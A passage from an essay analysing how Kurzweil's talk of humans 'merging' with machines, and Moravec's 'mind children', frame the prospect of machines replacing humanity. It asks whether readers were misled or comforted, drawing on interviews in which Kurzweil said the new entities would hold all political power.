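But "mind children" hides the prospect of replacement less than "merging" does. Parents expect to die before their children, and heirs inherit when someone dies, so a reader who accepts that robots are humanity's heirs has partly accepted that humanity will be gone. Moravec sometimes blurred this point by leaving it to the reader's point of view whether humanity had a successor or had transformed itself. "Merging" does not suggest that humanity will be gone, because two rivers that merge both seem to carry on.

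### Misleading readers, comforting them and meaning to

One of the claims against Kurzweil is that readers came away with a false belief. This is hard to sustain for the book as a whole, which describes the loss of power, the shrinking number of MOSHs and the gap in intelligence quite plainly. But after hundreds of pages about people moving into computers, most readers would probably assume that the "software-based humans" had once been biological humans, and nothing in Kurzweil's forecast supports that assumption. Readers who believed it were misled on the most important point, even if Kurzweil was sincere in every sentence of the chapter.

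A reader can also take comfort without believing anything false. The Christian Science Monitor gives the most direct evidence of such comfort, but its reporter attributed it to Kurzweil's manner and did not mention merging as a reason. Killheffer felt something like panic at Moravec's future and less at Kurzweil's. His reactions might have differed in the same way if Kurzweil had never talked of merging, because Moravec also had his machines consume the universe.

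The talk of merging did not comfort other readers. Kurzweil told both Lyons and The Christian Science Monitor that some people came away from the book depressed.

Lyons asked Kurzweil whether his forecast was good news. Kurzweil replied that the depressed readers had got the idea that human beings were ending, and that "actually we will continue, but in a much more profound way", by merging with machines. So he did offer merging as a comfort to people who had understood the book as a forecast of replacement, but this was deceptive only if he didn't believe it himself.

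Kurzweil told Lyons that he would probably have himself scanned, and that he might then be jealous of the new Ray, who would share his longings and be better placed to fulfil them. He would have no reason to be jealous if he were sure that he would wake up as the new Ray. He seems to have believed in the comfort he offered while doubting that all of it would apply to him. He was also open about who would be in charge. Just before Lyons asked whether this was good news, Kurzweil had said of the new entities, "They will have all the political power."
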